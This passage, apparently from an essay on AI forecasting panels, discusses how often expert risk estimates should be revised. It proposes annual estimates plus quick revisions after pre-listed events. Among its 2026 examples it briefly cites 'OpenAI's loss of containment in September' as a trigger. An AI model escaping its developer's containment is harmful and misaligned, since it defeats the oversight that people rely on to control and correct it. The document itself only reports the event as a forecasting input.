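Updating takes time, though. The Delphi study's three rounds took about three months, so a panel that used the same method and let its figures expire after six months would spend half its time collecting new ones. The International AI Safety Report (2025) faced a similar problem and added short updates between its annual editions. The first two appeared less than six weeks apart. An AI panel could likewise publish full estimates once a year and ask a smaller group for a quick revision after events it had listed in advance. The list should include a new licensing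 law, a serious accident, and a jump in capability beyond what the experts had assumed.

In 2026 such a list might have led to two or three revisions, depending on how the panel worded it. OpenAI's loss of containment in September and the companies' agreement on audits would be strong candidates. Anthropic's decision in February would count only if the panel had listed changes in company policy. When an estimate expires, people should stop using it for new decisions, but the panel should keep it on record and score it where possible.
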